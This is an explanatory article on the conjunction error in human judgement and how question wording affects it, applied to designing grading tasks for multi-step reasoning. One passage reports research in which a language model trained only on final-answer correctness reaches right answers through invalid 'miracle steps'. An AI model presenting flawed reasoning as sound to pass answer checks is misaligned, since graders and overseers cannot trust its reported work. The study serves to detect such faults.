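# Reducing conjunction errors in judgement and in the rating of reasoning

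## What a conjunction error is and where it can enter the rating of reasoning

A conjunction is a claim that joins two or more simpler claims, called its components, with "and". Someone makes a conjunction error when they judge a conjunction more probable than one of its components, which contradicts probability theory whatever the facts of the case. Psychologists have studied the error since the 1970s, mostly with short written problems about people, illnesses and future events. The error is also relevant to newer work in which people grade the written reasoning of AI systems. For example, the claim that a ten-step solution to a mathematics problem is entirely right is a conjunction with ten components, one for each step.

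### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule states that the probability that A and B are both true is at most the probability that A is true, and at most the probability that B is true. The proof treats an event as a set of possibilities and uses two facts: the probabilities of parts that do not overlap add up to the probability of the whole, and no probability is below zero. Divide the possibilities in which B is true into those in which A is true as well and those in which A is false. Then

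P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(B). The two are equal only when B has no chance of occurring without A. By the same argument, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A).

Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, illustrate the rule with a pack of cards. The pack holds 26 red cards and four queens, but only two red queens, so a red queen is less likely to be drawn than either a red card or a queen. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the rule holds whether or not A and B are independent. It can also be applied without knowing the true probabilities. Estimates of 30% for B and 40% for "A and B" cannot both be right, however likely B really is. This makes the rule useful for checking judgements where no one can look up the correct answer.

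### The Linda problem and representativeness

The standard test of the rule is the Linda problem. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In the simplest version, Tversky and Kahneman gave this description to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia and asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first, whatever Linda is like.

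Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by representativeness, which is how well a case matches a stereotype or model. Linda's description matches the stereotype of a feminist but not that of a bank teller. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the match, so people who use the match in place of probability will rank the longer claim higher, even though an extra detail can never make a claim more probable.

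Several of their results support this account. When 88 other students ranked statements about Linda by how closely she resembled a typical member of each group, 85% placed "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". The average ranks for resemblance and probability were almost the same, with a correlation of .98. When the researchers removed the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the conjunction below its components. This result is more telling because the wording of the claims had not changed, so the wording alone cannot have produced the error.

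People can tell resemblance and frequency apart when asked plainly about one or the other. In a group of 105 Stanford students, 68% said that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more representative of a female Stanford student than weighing more than 135 pounds. In another group, 78% said that more female students weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125.

Critics replied that representativeness was too vague to predict when the error would occur. The review chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* offers a more exact version, inductive confirmation, which is the degree to which evidence raises the probability of a claim, whatever that probability was to begin with. One experiment in the chapter separates confirmation from probability. Participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance, and chose the most probable of three claims: that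 O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Most people judge umbrella ownership more probable than giving lessons, but the violin degree supports only the lessons. Of the wrong choices, 83% were for the conjunction with music lessons. This suggests that people are drawn to a conjunction more by an added claim that fits the rest of the story than by one that is merely likely.

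The newest test partly supports the original explanation, representativeness. Marshall and Meins compared judgements about people with judgements about stated odds. In the odds problems, either a single player or both members of a two-player team had to draw a blue poker chip from a bag. Asking adults to think aloud reduced conjunction errors about people but did not significantly change errors about chips. Representativeness may therefore explain errors about people better than errors about chips.

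Some people who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case choosing the second is not an error. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 other students to rate each claim separately on a nine-point scale, which would make that reading less natural. The conjunction averaged 5.6 and the component 3.5, and 82% of the students rated the conjunction higher. Later researchers did more to prevent the misreading, for example by adding "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option. Error rates fell, but the error remained common. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* concludes that the original rates were somewhat inflated, but that the error can still affect more than half of judgements when the scenario is suitable and the wording careful.

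The figure of 85% can't be assumed to hold for any other task. In the three studies by Marshall and Meins, errors in judging people ranged from 22–34% in one sample to 67–74% in another, although all the adults were psychology students at the same university and followed the same procedure. The researchers found no obvious reason for the difference. A team that wants to know how often its own raters make the error will have to measure it.

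### Physicians judging patients

Linda is fictional, and students have no special knowledge of her, so Tversky and Kahneman turned to people with expert knowledge of the cases they were judging. They gave short clinical problems to 103 practising internists, 37 from a postgraduate course at Harvard and 66 from the New England Medical Center. In one problem, a 55-year-old woman has a blood clot in the lung ten days after a gall-bladder operation. The physicians ranked six conditions by how likely she was to experience them. One was hemiparesis, a partial paralysis that is very untypical of such a clot. Another was hemiparesis together with dyspnea, the shortness of breath that is typical of such a clot.

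Across five problems of this type, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination above the untypical symptom alone, with a range of 73% to 100%, so expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. Misreading does not explain much of the result either. The instructions reminded the physicians that a patient could have more than one condition, and when the researchers asked 62 of them afterwards, 60 said they had read each symptom as one among several. In a discussion with 24 other physicians who had made the same errors, nobody defended the answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

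Medical evidence of this kind was scarce for a long time. In *Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians' Probability Judgment*, Crupi, Elia and colleagues (2018) knew of more than 100 studies of the error but found only one other with medical content. In that study, about half of a group of early medical students rated "runny nose and diarrhea" as more likely than "diarrhea" for a patient with a cold. The physicians in the 2018 study often judged a conjunction more likely than both of its components. In *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, 68.6% of residents made the error on a clinical problem.

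All of these problems pair a typical sign with an untypical one. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, used problems that are more like a chain of reasoning. They asked 215 obstetricians and lung specialists about outcomes that depend on two events in sequence. For example, a biopsy finds cancer only if the nodule is cancerous and the biopsy detects it. By their count, 78.1% of the physicians made a conjunction error. That count includes some who gave the sequence the same probability as its less likely event, which the conjunction rule by itself allows, so the share who broke the rule is probably lower.

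Arkes and colleagues argue that representativeness cannot explain these answers, because neither event in the sequence was unusual. They suspect that many physicians do not know, or do not think to use, the rule for multiplying probabilities. If they are right, people who grade chains of reasoning could make conjunction errors because a story fits well or because they have trouble combining several uncertain steps, and a remedy for one cause may not help with the other.

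### Three kinds of test

How often an experiment finds the error depends partly on whether anyone has to look at the two claims together. Tversky and Kahneman used three kinds of test:

- In an indirect test, one group judges the conjunction and another group judges the component. Nobody compares the two.
- In a direct but subtle test, the same person judges both, but nothing draws attention to the fact that one claim includes the other. Participants in the main Linda study ranked eight statements: the conjunction, its two components and five filler items, which are extra statements that are neither.
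- In a direct and transparent test, the same person judges both in a format that makes their relation plain, as in the two-way choice between "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement".

Tversky and Kahneman expected people to do better when they could see both claims, and were surprised to find no improvement in the subtle test. Students without training in statistics gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, with 1 as most probable, whether or not both statements were in the same list. Doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory did hardly better in the subtle test, where 85% made the error on the Linda problem, compared with 89% of the untrained students. Training in statistics made a clear difference only in the most transparent versions.

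The same researchers reserved the word "fallacy" for violations in direct comparisons and used "error" for violations that appear only between groups. They called a mistake a fallacy if most people who made it would agree, after an explanation, that it was conceptual and that they should have known better. An indirect test cannot show this about anyone, because each participant gives only one of the two inconsistent judgements. Many later authors use "conjunction fallacy" for both cases. "Conjunction error" is the wider term for a judgement, by one person or across groups, that ranks a conjunction above one of its components.

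Rating work probably resembles the indirect test most closely, because a grader normally sees one solution and gives it one score, and no one asks her to compare "every step is right" with "step 3 is right". Tversky and Kahneman made a similar point about physicians, judges and entrepreneurs, who tend to concentrate on one critical event and have few chances to discover that their estimates conflict.

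Their example of professional judgement comes from a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, where 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in the following year. One group gave a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14%. Another group gave a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension an average of 0.47%. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, and the two events together seemed more likely than the suspension alone. Written reasoning consists largely of such links, in which one statement gives a reason for the next.

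### What lies inside what in a multi-step answer

Applying the conjunction rule to a graded solution requires identifying which claims about the solution are nested. Two claims are nested if the wider one is true whenever the narrower one is.

| Claim | Compared with | Relation | Limit on the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is right | Step 3 is right | The first lies inside the second | The first cannot be more probable |
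| The answer is right and the argument is sound | The answer is right | The first lies inside the second | The first cannot be more probable |
| Answer X is right | Rival answer Y is right | Usually not nested | Either may be more probable |

The first row implies that, however long a solution is, the probability that every step is right is at most the probability that the least certain step is right. A grader who is 60% sure of step 3 and 75% sure that every step is right has made a conjunction error, even if the solution turns out to be correct. Each further uncertain step usually lowers the probability that the whole solution is right, but a well-connected argument may seem more convincing as it grows, particularly if the new steps fit the rest as well as the music lessons fitted the violinist.

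In the second row, the argument includes everything that leads to the answer. If every step is right and the last step states the answer to the problem as set, then the answer is right too. So a grader should not be more confident that the argument is sound than that the answer is right. But a grader can reasonably be almost certain of an answer while doubting the argument for it.

The conjunction rule applies to two answers only when one contains everything in the other and adds something more, and then only to the question of whether everything in each answer is true. Preferring a longer, more detailed answer is therefore not always a conjunction error. Suppose one solution reaches 12 in three lines and another reaches 15 in twelve lines. Since 12 and 15 cannot both be correct, neither answer contains the other, and a grader who prefers the longer solution has broken no rule of probability.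 She may be wrong, and length may have swayed her, but that would be a different mistake.

Even in that case the wording of the task matters. Tversky and Kahneman point out that someone who asks what Linda is up to these days might reasonably prefer to hear "feminist bank teller", because it is more informative and only slightly less likely to be true. A forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% can likewise be more useful than a safer one of 3% to 12%. They did not think this preference explained their results, since people made the same errors in numerical estimates and in bets. But a quality score alone cannot reveal a conjunction error, because a grader told to choose the better or more helpful response is weighing information as well as truth, and may properly favour detail.

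The conjunction rule applies only when both claims are judged on the same evidence. In the Linda experiments, everyone read the same description, whichever claims they judged. If one group of graders sees only an answer and another also sees its derivation, the second group may well be justifiably more confident, because a good derivation is evidence for the answer. A fair indirect test with written solutions would show both groups the whole solution and vary only the claim they judge.

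### Why a right answer can follow from a wrong step

The distinction between a right answer and a right answer with a sound argument would matter little if the two always came together. They often do not. A false statement can lead to a true conclusion, and a later mistake can cancel an earlier one. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined solutions by a small language model, one that its developers had trained only on whether its final answers were correct. They sorted the faults they found in solutions with correct final answers into six types:

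- In 34 cases the model applied an operation without checking that it was permissible, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, and the omission happened to do no harm.
- In 22 cases an invalid method gave the right number by coincidence. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct.
- In 21 cases the model tested a few examples and declared a general rule that happened to be true.
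- In another 21 cases, which Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, the correct expression appeared abruptly after a confused or invalid derivation.
- In 18 cases the model made an unproven assumption that happened to hold, for instance that a triangle was equilateral.
- In 15 cases the error had no effect on what the question asked. A solution may arrive at x = −5 where x is 5, when the question asks only for the absolute value.

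Mang and colleagues think that the model's memory of its training material is a likely contributor to miracle steps. When they made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 leading candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. The model could apparently reach many answers without the reasoning it wrote down. A correct final answer therefore gives a grader weaker evidence that the earlier steps are sound than it would if the model could only have reached the answer through those steps.

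Larger models from 2025 had the same fault on a set of 32 hard questions, at rates from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These rates do not describe mathematics problems in general, because the researchers picked questions on which the small model's correct answers all rested on bad reasoning. The rates also measure faults in the solutions, not how often graders judge "right and sound" more likely than "right". The psychological experiments show how common that error is only for short problems about people, patients and events.

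### The choices open to the designer of a rating task

The designer of a rating task first has to choose the question, because it determines which of the nested claims the grader judges. "Is this solution correct?" could refer to the answer, the argument or both. An audit prompt for an AI judge in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) removes this ambiguity by requiring the judge to mark the reasoning as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even if the final answer is correct, and to identify the earliest flawed step. Choosing the question also includes choosing the response mode (a rank, a choice, a rating or a numerical estimate) and deciding whether to ask how probable it is that this solution is right or how many out of 100 solutions like it would be right.

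The designer of a rating task separately chooses whether to show the wider and the narrower claim together or on different occasions, and whether to make their nesting visible or leave the grader to notice it. The designer also chooses between holistic rating, where the grader gives one score for the whole answer, and step-level grading, where the grader gives a verdict on each step. Tversky and Kahneman thought that breaking a judgement into parts gave some protection against conjunction errors, and in their health-survey problem an extra question about one component cut the error rate sharply.

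Either the grader combines the verdicts on separate steps into one score in her head, or software combines them by a fixed formula. The physicians' estimates for two-event sequences are a reason to be wary of leaving this to the grader. The remaining choices are who the graders are, what training and pay they receive, and whether they work alone. Graders need to know the subject to find a wrong step in a proof, but the internists had such knowledge of their patients and still made the conjunction error in nine out of ten rankings.

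## Asking for counts instead of probabilities

A designer can ask graders how probable it is that a solution is right, or how many solutions out of a group would be right. The second form is called a frequency format. The conjunction rule applies to both. If 100 women are like Linda, the feminist bank tellers among them cannot outnumber the bank tellers. In several experiments, people broke the rule far less often when they gave counts instead of probabilities. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason matters to anyone who wants to use counts on material very different from the Linda problem, such as a mathematical proof.

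Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, used these two versions of the problem:

| | Probability version | Frequency version |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the features | Linda, a single person | 200 women chosen for an opinion poll |
| What participants judge | Whether Linda is a bank teller, an active feminist, or both | How many of the women are bank tellers, active feminists, or both |
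| Form of the answer | A ranking by probability | A number out of 200 |

In the frequency column, the question is about a group of stated size instead of an individual, the word "probability" is gone, and people answer with a number instead of a rank. An experiment that compares only these two versions can show that the frequency version works better, but not which change is responsible.

### How large the effect is

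Fiedler (1988) gave people seven problems, one of them about Linda. When they ranked the statements by probability, they made conjunction errors 73% of the time on average. When Fiedler instead asked how many out of 100 people like Linda each statement applied to, the figure fell to 23%. In a second experiment with five problems, the error rates were 70% and 25%.

Jones, Jones Taylor and Frisch (1995) found almost no effect. Over two problems, again including Linda, participants made errors 85% of the time with probabilities and 81% with frequencies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer, who compared the early studies, point out that this team did not publish the exact wording and that its participants may have given percentages instead of counts. Without the wording, it is hard to tell whether the study asked a different question from Fiedler's or failed to reproduce the effect.

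Reeves and Lockhart (1993) reported a third result, between these two, with 59% errors for ordinary descriptions and 35% for what they called frequency problems. The stories in these problems included counts, but participants didn't give counts as answers. For example, they read that one man goes to a certain bar five nights a week and another only one, and then ranked statements about who would be there by probability.

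For the Linda problem alone, Hertwig and Gigerenzer list five conditions in which people estimated counts, with error rates of 0%, 13%, 17%, 22% and 85%, the last from Jones and colleagues. The median is 17%, compared with 87% for rankings by probability across 17 conditions in ten studies. The four lower rates agree well, but two come from Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves and two from Fiedler, so the evidence for a large effect comes from few laboratories. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, describe the evidence as mixed, citing Wedell and Moro (2007), who compared the two kinds of question in several scenarios and found no systematic difference.

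### What people take "probability" to mean

Hertwig and Gigerenzer think that counts help mainly because the word "probability" is ambiguous. In mathematics it has a few precise meanings, such as a relative frequency or a degree of belief that obeys certain rules. In ordinary speech and in dictionaries, "probable" can also mean plausible, conceivable or well supported by evidence. Someone who thinks the question is about how plausible a story about Linda sounds can rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" without breaking any rule, because the conjunction rule does not apply to plausibility.

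Their explanation of why people choose such a meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant. If the question is about mathematical probability, the description of Linda is irrelevant to comparing "bank teller" with "feminist bank teller", because the conjunction rule gives the same answer for any woman. Participants who expect the description to be relevant will therefore look for a meaning of "probability" that makes it relevant.

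To find out what people understood by "probability", Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the probability version to 18 students at the University of Munich, 15 of whom made the conjunction error. Each student then had to explain the task to an imaginary participant who spoke little German and did not know the word "probability". Only seven (18%) of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common paraphrase overall was "possibility". Of the 15 students who had made the error, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase. When 20 other Munich students did the same with "frequency", 54 of their 55 paraphrases referred to numbers or proportions, and none of the 20 had made the error.

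The contrast between the two words is large, but it does not prove that the first group's interpretation of the word caused their answers. They gave their paraphrases after ranking the statements, so a student who had judged by resemblance might have described the task to fit what she had just done. A loose paraphrase is also weak evidence that a student understood the word loosely, because few people could define "probability" well for a foreigner on the spot, whereas "how many" is easy to restate. The study was in German, and the word *wahrscheinlich* has its own history and associations.

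A second experiment tested the account without relying on paraphrases. If people look for a use for Linda's description, giving it a use beforehand should make them more likely to interpret "probability" mathematically. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked some students in Salzburg how well Linda matched their idea of a bank teller, of a feminist and of a feminist bank teller before asking for the ranking by probability. Errors fell from 88% (21 of 24 students) to 59% (13 of 22). Among students who also thought aloud, they fell from 82% (18 of 22) to 27% (6 of 22). The researchers had no explanation for the larger drop among students who thought aloud.

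Of the 16 students who gave the right ranking after the question about typicality, five mentioned while thinking aloud that one class includes the other. Seven ranked the conjunction last because they thought that a bank teller could not be a feminist. That reason has nothing to do with the conjunction rule, and they would not have had it if the two components had gone together well. A fall in the error rate can therefore overstate how many people have noticed that one claim contains the other.

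Replacing "probability" with another everyday word makes no difference. Macdonald and Gilhooly (1990) asked one group to rank eight statements about Linda by probability and another to rank them by "believability", and the average ranks were nearly identical. This suggests that asking "how believable is this solution?" on a grading form would be no better than asking "how probable is it that this solution is right?" It might be worse, because it explicitly encourages the interpretation that Hertwig and Gigerenzer blame for the error.

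### Which part of the question matters

Tversky and Kahneman, who saw the effect of counts in a health-survey problem, had explained it differently. They suggested that mentioning a number of individual cases leads people to picture the cases as a set, which makes it easy to see that one class lies inside another. On this view a designer should describe the group and state its size, whereas on Hertwig and Gigerenzer's view the most important step is to remove the word "probability".

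To try to separate the two explanations, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave each of 98 students in Salzburg one of four versions of the Linda problem. They started from the full frequency version and removed the cues to the group one at a time. In the fourth version, they kept the cues but asked for a probability.

| Who has Linda's features | Size of the group | Estimate asked for | Conjunction errors |
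|---|---|---|---|
| 200 women in a poll | Stated | How many women | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Linda, with other women who fit her description | Stated | How many women | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Linda, with other women who fit her description | Not stated | How many women | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| 200 women in a poll, from whom Linda is drawn by chance | Stated | Probability | 16 of 24 (67%) |

Removing the cues hardly changed the error rate, and keeping them did not prevent errors when the question asked for a probability. The groups were so small that one student changed the rate by about four points. The first three rows differ by only one or two students, but samples this small could easily hide a real difference of 20 points. The gap between the last row and the others is too large to attribute to chance in the same way.

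The experiment supports asking "how many" more strongly than it supports any explanation of why that wording works. The third version no longer states the size of the group but still asks how many of "these women" are bank tellers, which directs attention to a set of women. The fourth version makes two changes at once, bringing back the word "probability" and asking about one woman. A defender of Tversky and Kahneman could argue that asking for a count is itself the cue, whatever else the text contains.

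Other evidence suggests that the word "probability" is only part of the cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, without mentioning probability, and 56% still chose the conjunction. In another bet, students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the beginning, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Among the 260 students, 65% of those who played for real money and 62% of the others chose the longer sequence.

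Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that 56% is well below the 89% that Tversky and Kahneman found in their standard version, as one would expect if the word contributed to the error. For the die, they borrow Macdonald's (1986) argument that some students may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order. In that case the longer sequence is the better bet, with a probability of 8.2% against 4.1%. This is a fair point about the die, but it does not explain the result for Linda, where more than half of the students chose a bet that could not be the better one.

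### Estimates, ranks and rating scales

A good part of the difference between the two versions comes from whether people estimate probabilities as numbers or rank the statements. Hertwig and Chase (1998) ran three studies with 460 participants (students at German and American universities, and members of the public). On the Linda problem, the error rate was about 30 percentage points lower among those who gave numbers than among those who ranked the statements. Hertwig and Chase think people apply rules for combining probabilities when they have to produce a number, but not when they only have to rank statements.

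Erdfelder, Bröder and Brandt (1998) found about the same difference between estimating counts and ranking them. From these results, Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute roughly 30 points of the 70-point gap between ranking probabilities and estimating counts to asking for estimates. They attribute the other 30 to 40 to asking about frequency, since people who rank by frequency make that many fewer errors than people who rank by probability. In their own experiment, which fits this division, students who estimated a probability made errors 67% of the time, compared with 88% in an earlier group who ranked.

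A designer can therefore get part of the benefit by asking for a number, even if the question has to be about a single solution. A rating scale may not give the same benefit. When Tversky and Kahneman's students rated Linda on a nine-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", 82% rated the conjunction higher, which is close to the rate for a simple choice. The comparison is loose because the students and laboratories differed, but it is still a reason to prefer a box for a number to a row of labelled points, at least until someone has compared the two on graded solutions.

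None of these experiments asked people to judge written reasoning. In a grading task, the solution replaces Linda's description as the detailed text that the reader expects to use. If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, some graders who see the word "probability" will report how convincing the solution sounds. But a grader checking algebra may interpret the word more mathematically than a student reading about a stranger's character, so asking for counts may help less. Hertwig and Gigerenzer expect a problem's subject to affect how people interpret the word. In a problem about the tennis player Boris Becker, they found errors in 14 of 24 answers when they asked for probabilities, a lower rate than for Linda, and in 2 of 23 when they asked for counts.

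### Whether people misread "bank teller"

Asking for counts might also reduce errors by stopping people from reading "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. The nine-point ratings make it unlikely that this misreading explains most errors.

Tversky and Kahneman then spelled out the wider statement by adding that Linda might or might not be an active feminist, in a phrase beginning "whether or not". The addition helped prevent a misreading, but 57% of 75 students still rated the conjunction higher. When separate groups rated the three statements, the average was 3.3 for the plain "bank teller", 3.9 for the version with "whether or not", and 4.5 for the conjunction. The first two statements mean the same, but the added phrase made the second seem more likely because it mentioned feminism.

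Later attempts to prevent the misreading had mixed results. With a similar phrase, Messer and Griggs (1993) reduced errors from 77% to 56%. Macdonald and Gilhooly reduced them from 75% to 21%, but they also asked what would be true of Linda in ten years, so the phrase may not account for the whole drop. Dulany and Hilton (1991) asked people afterwards what they had understood. Of 61 participants, 32 had made the error, but only 16 of these said they had taken "bank teller" literally. By that count, 26% had clearly broken the rule, half the apparent rate. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimated that between 20% and 50% of people misread the statement.

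Tversky and Kahneman used a different problem in 1980, after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title. They asked 93 people to rank possible outcomes if he reached the next final. Most of them (72%) thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. To check how people understood these statements, the researchers showed 56 Stanford students made-up results as strings of letters. For instance, LWWLW meant that Borg lost the first and fourth sets and won the other three. The students marked which statements each result agreed with.

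Nearly all of them marked the results literally. They accepted "Borg will lose the first set" whether he went on to win or lose the match, and accepted the conjunction only when both parts were true. This shows that the sentences have a clear literal meaning for people who are comparing them with results. The people who did the ranking may not have had that meaning in mind, because they were a different group and had no results in front of them. The exercise could still help in a grading project if, before the real work begins, graders marked a few solutions as agreeing or disagreeing with "the final answer is right" and "the final answer is right and every step is right". That would reveal anyone who reads the first statement as implying that the argument is faulty.

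### Two meanings of "and"

Asking for counts can introduce its own ambiguity. "We invited friends and colleagues" normally means that some guests were friends and others were colleagues, not that every guest was both. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, argue that some people read "how many are bank tellers and active feminists?" the same way and add the two groups together. Their total can then be larger than the number of bank tellers without being a mistake. The original sentence, "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", did not have this problem because it describes one person and can only mean that she is both.

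The dispute began with a 1996 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, in which people estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. When the same people judged both claims, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. But when one group estimated the number of bank tellers and another the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", the second group's median was higher. Asking for counts had not prevented the error between groups, unless the second group took the phrase to mean all the bank tellers plus all the active feminists.

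Hertwig and colleagues tested that possibility by asking 119 people, mostly students in Berlin, to each estimate how many of 100 women like Linda belonged to one group. Each participant then shaded the part of a diagram of two overlapping circles that matched that group.

| Group to be counted | Participants | Average estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 30 | 7.1 | 5 |
| Feminist bank tellers | 30 | 8.4 | 4 |
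| Bank tellers and active feminists | 59 | 21.8 | 7 |
| – those who shaded only the overlap | 45 | 10.2 | 5 |
| – those who shaded both circles | 14 | 59.1 | 68 |

The 14 people who had added the groups raised the average for all 59 far above the average for bank tellers. Without them, the difference was no longer statistically significant. During the task, 27 of the 59 asked the experimenter what "and" meant. None of the 30 people who judged "feminist bank tellers" had this difficulty, and all of them shaded the overlap or part of it.

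These figures show that the ambiguity is real and can be large enough to look like a conjunction error, but not that the error vanishes without it. There should be fewer feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, and probably far fewer if many bank tellers are not feminists, but the two averages were about the same. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could not have detected a modest error. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) had already found that the error sometimes survived with the phrase "feminist bank tellers".

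Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) wrote a question meant to remove every misreading at once. They asked people to imagine 100 individuals chosen at random in Scandinavia and to say whether the largest group would be those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, or those with blond hair and without blue eyes. The third option makes it unnatural to read the first as excluding blue eyes, and the question asks about numbers of people without using the word "probability". Even so, 46% chose blond hair and blue eyes. In separate questions, most participants showed they knew that anyone with both features has blond hair. Tentori and colleagues concluded that the error is a genuine mistake in reasoning about chance.

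Hertwig and colleagues accept that the Scandinavian question was carefully phrased, but they think that ranking tasks create ambiguities which numerical estimates avoid. The question asks people to pick a group, so it leaves open whether the same people would have written a larger number for the conjunction. Tentori and colleagues showed that mentioning 100 people and avoiding the word "probability" is not enough to prevent conjunction errors when the answer is a choice. Hertwig and colleagues found that even a numerical estimate can mislead when "and" is ambiguous. Together, these results suggest that a careful question would ask for a number and make the overlap explicit.

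### Counts that people read from a display

In all of these experiments people had to guess the numbers. An interface might instead show the grader figures, such as how often a system's earlier solutions had proved right, and ask for a conclusion based on them. Counts have helped people with one task of this kind, working out how likely a disease is after a positive test. Stegmüller and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given counts.

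They tested whether this advantage extends to joint probabilities, the probability that two things are both true. They gave 335 students in Bavaria one problem about breast cancer screening and one about school courses, with probabilities in one problem and counts in the other. In the count version of the screening problem, 200 of 10,000 women have cancer and 160 of those 200 test positive, so 160 of the 10,000 have cancer and test positive. In the probability version, a student has to take 80% of 2%, which is 1.6%.

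Counts had no general advantage. They helped in a double tree, a diagram that splits the same cases by disease from one end and by test result from the other. A tree of counts already contains both numbers needed, while readers of a probability tree have to multiply. In a two-by-two table, students did better with probabilities, probably because the answer, 1.6%, was already in one cell, while with counts they had to find and combine two numbers. For plain text the evidence is unclear, because the raw percentages favoured counts but a statistical model that allowed for differences between students favoured probabilities.

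The students calculated joint probabilities but did not compare them with the probability of a component, so the experiment gives no rate of conjunction errors. Its practical lesson applies only to displays, where the better format leaves the reader less to work out. For example, a panel could show a grader that "31 of the last 50 solutions had the right answer, and 24 of the 50 also had no wrong step." Both counts are out of the same total, so a second count larger than the first would look odd.

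### Wording a question for graders

For a solution to a mathematics problem, a frequency format might begin, "Imagine 100 answers with reasoning like this one's. How many of them are right?" Since "right" could refer to the answer or to the argument, it is better to ask two questions. The first would ask how many of the 100 reach the correct final answer, and the second how many of the same 100 both reach it and contain no wrong step. A grader who writes 70 for the first and 80 for the second has made a conjunction error.

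Nobody in the studies above tested these sentences on graders. The evidence from short problems supports the following choices as a starting point:

- Ask for a number. A rank or a choice between claims loses much of the benefit, and a scale from "unlikely" to "likely" may do so as well.
- Write "how many", and leave out "probable", "likely", "plausible" and "believable". Describing a group of 100 answers and then asking for the probability that this one is right would repeat the version in which 67% of students made the error.
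- Make the overlap explicit. "How many are correct and well argued?" leaves room for adding two groups together. "How many are both correct and free of wrong steps?" does not, and neither does a single noun phrase such as "correct answers with sound arguments".
- Be careful with reminders such as "whether or not the argument is sound". They reduce misreading, but may raise the estimate for the wider claim by bringing a sound argument to mind.

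It may also help to tell graders that the question is about numbers. Donovan and Epstein (1997) told their participants to treat the Linda problem and others as statistical problems in disguise and to ignore distracting information. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, errors were about 30 points lower than is usual for the Linda problem, though this comparison is between different studies. Graders could not follow the instruction to ignore distracting information, because they have to judge the details of the solution.

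Good wording will help less if each grader answers only one of the two questions. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked students how many of the 2,000 words in a passage from a novel would be seven-letter words ending in "ing", and how many would be seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place, so the first count can't be higher than the second. Of 31 students who answered both questions, 26% gave a higher number for the "ing" words. When separate groups of 31 answered one question each, the average estimate was 425 for the "ing" words and 212 for the wider class. The error between groups was large even though the questions asked for counts, didn't mention probability, and had no "and" to misread.

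### Choosing the group

The phrase "answers that argue like this one" leaves the reference class undefined. If the class includes only answers with exactly the same steps, then all 100 are right or all 100 are wrong, and the only sensible replies are 0 and 100. A number in between makes sense only for a broader class, and a grader might think of answers by the same system, answers to problems of the same difficulty, or answers that use the same method. Suppose a system solves 90 of 100 school algebra problems and 30 of 100 competition problems. For an algebra problem from a competition, a grader could defend either 90 or 30, depending on the class she has in mind.

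The vagueness of "like this" does little harm when detecting conjunction errors, as long as the grader has the same group of answers in mind for both questions. In any group, the answers that are right and soundly argued cannot outnumber the answers that are right. But if she thinks of the system's answers in general for the first question and only its careful ones for the second, she may write a larger number for the second without having reasoned badly about either. Putting both questions under one description of the group, with the words "of the same 100", makes such a change less likely.

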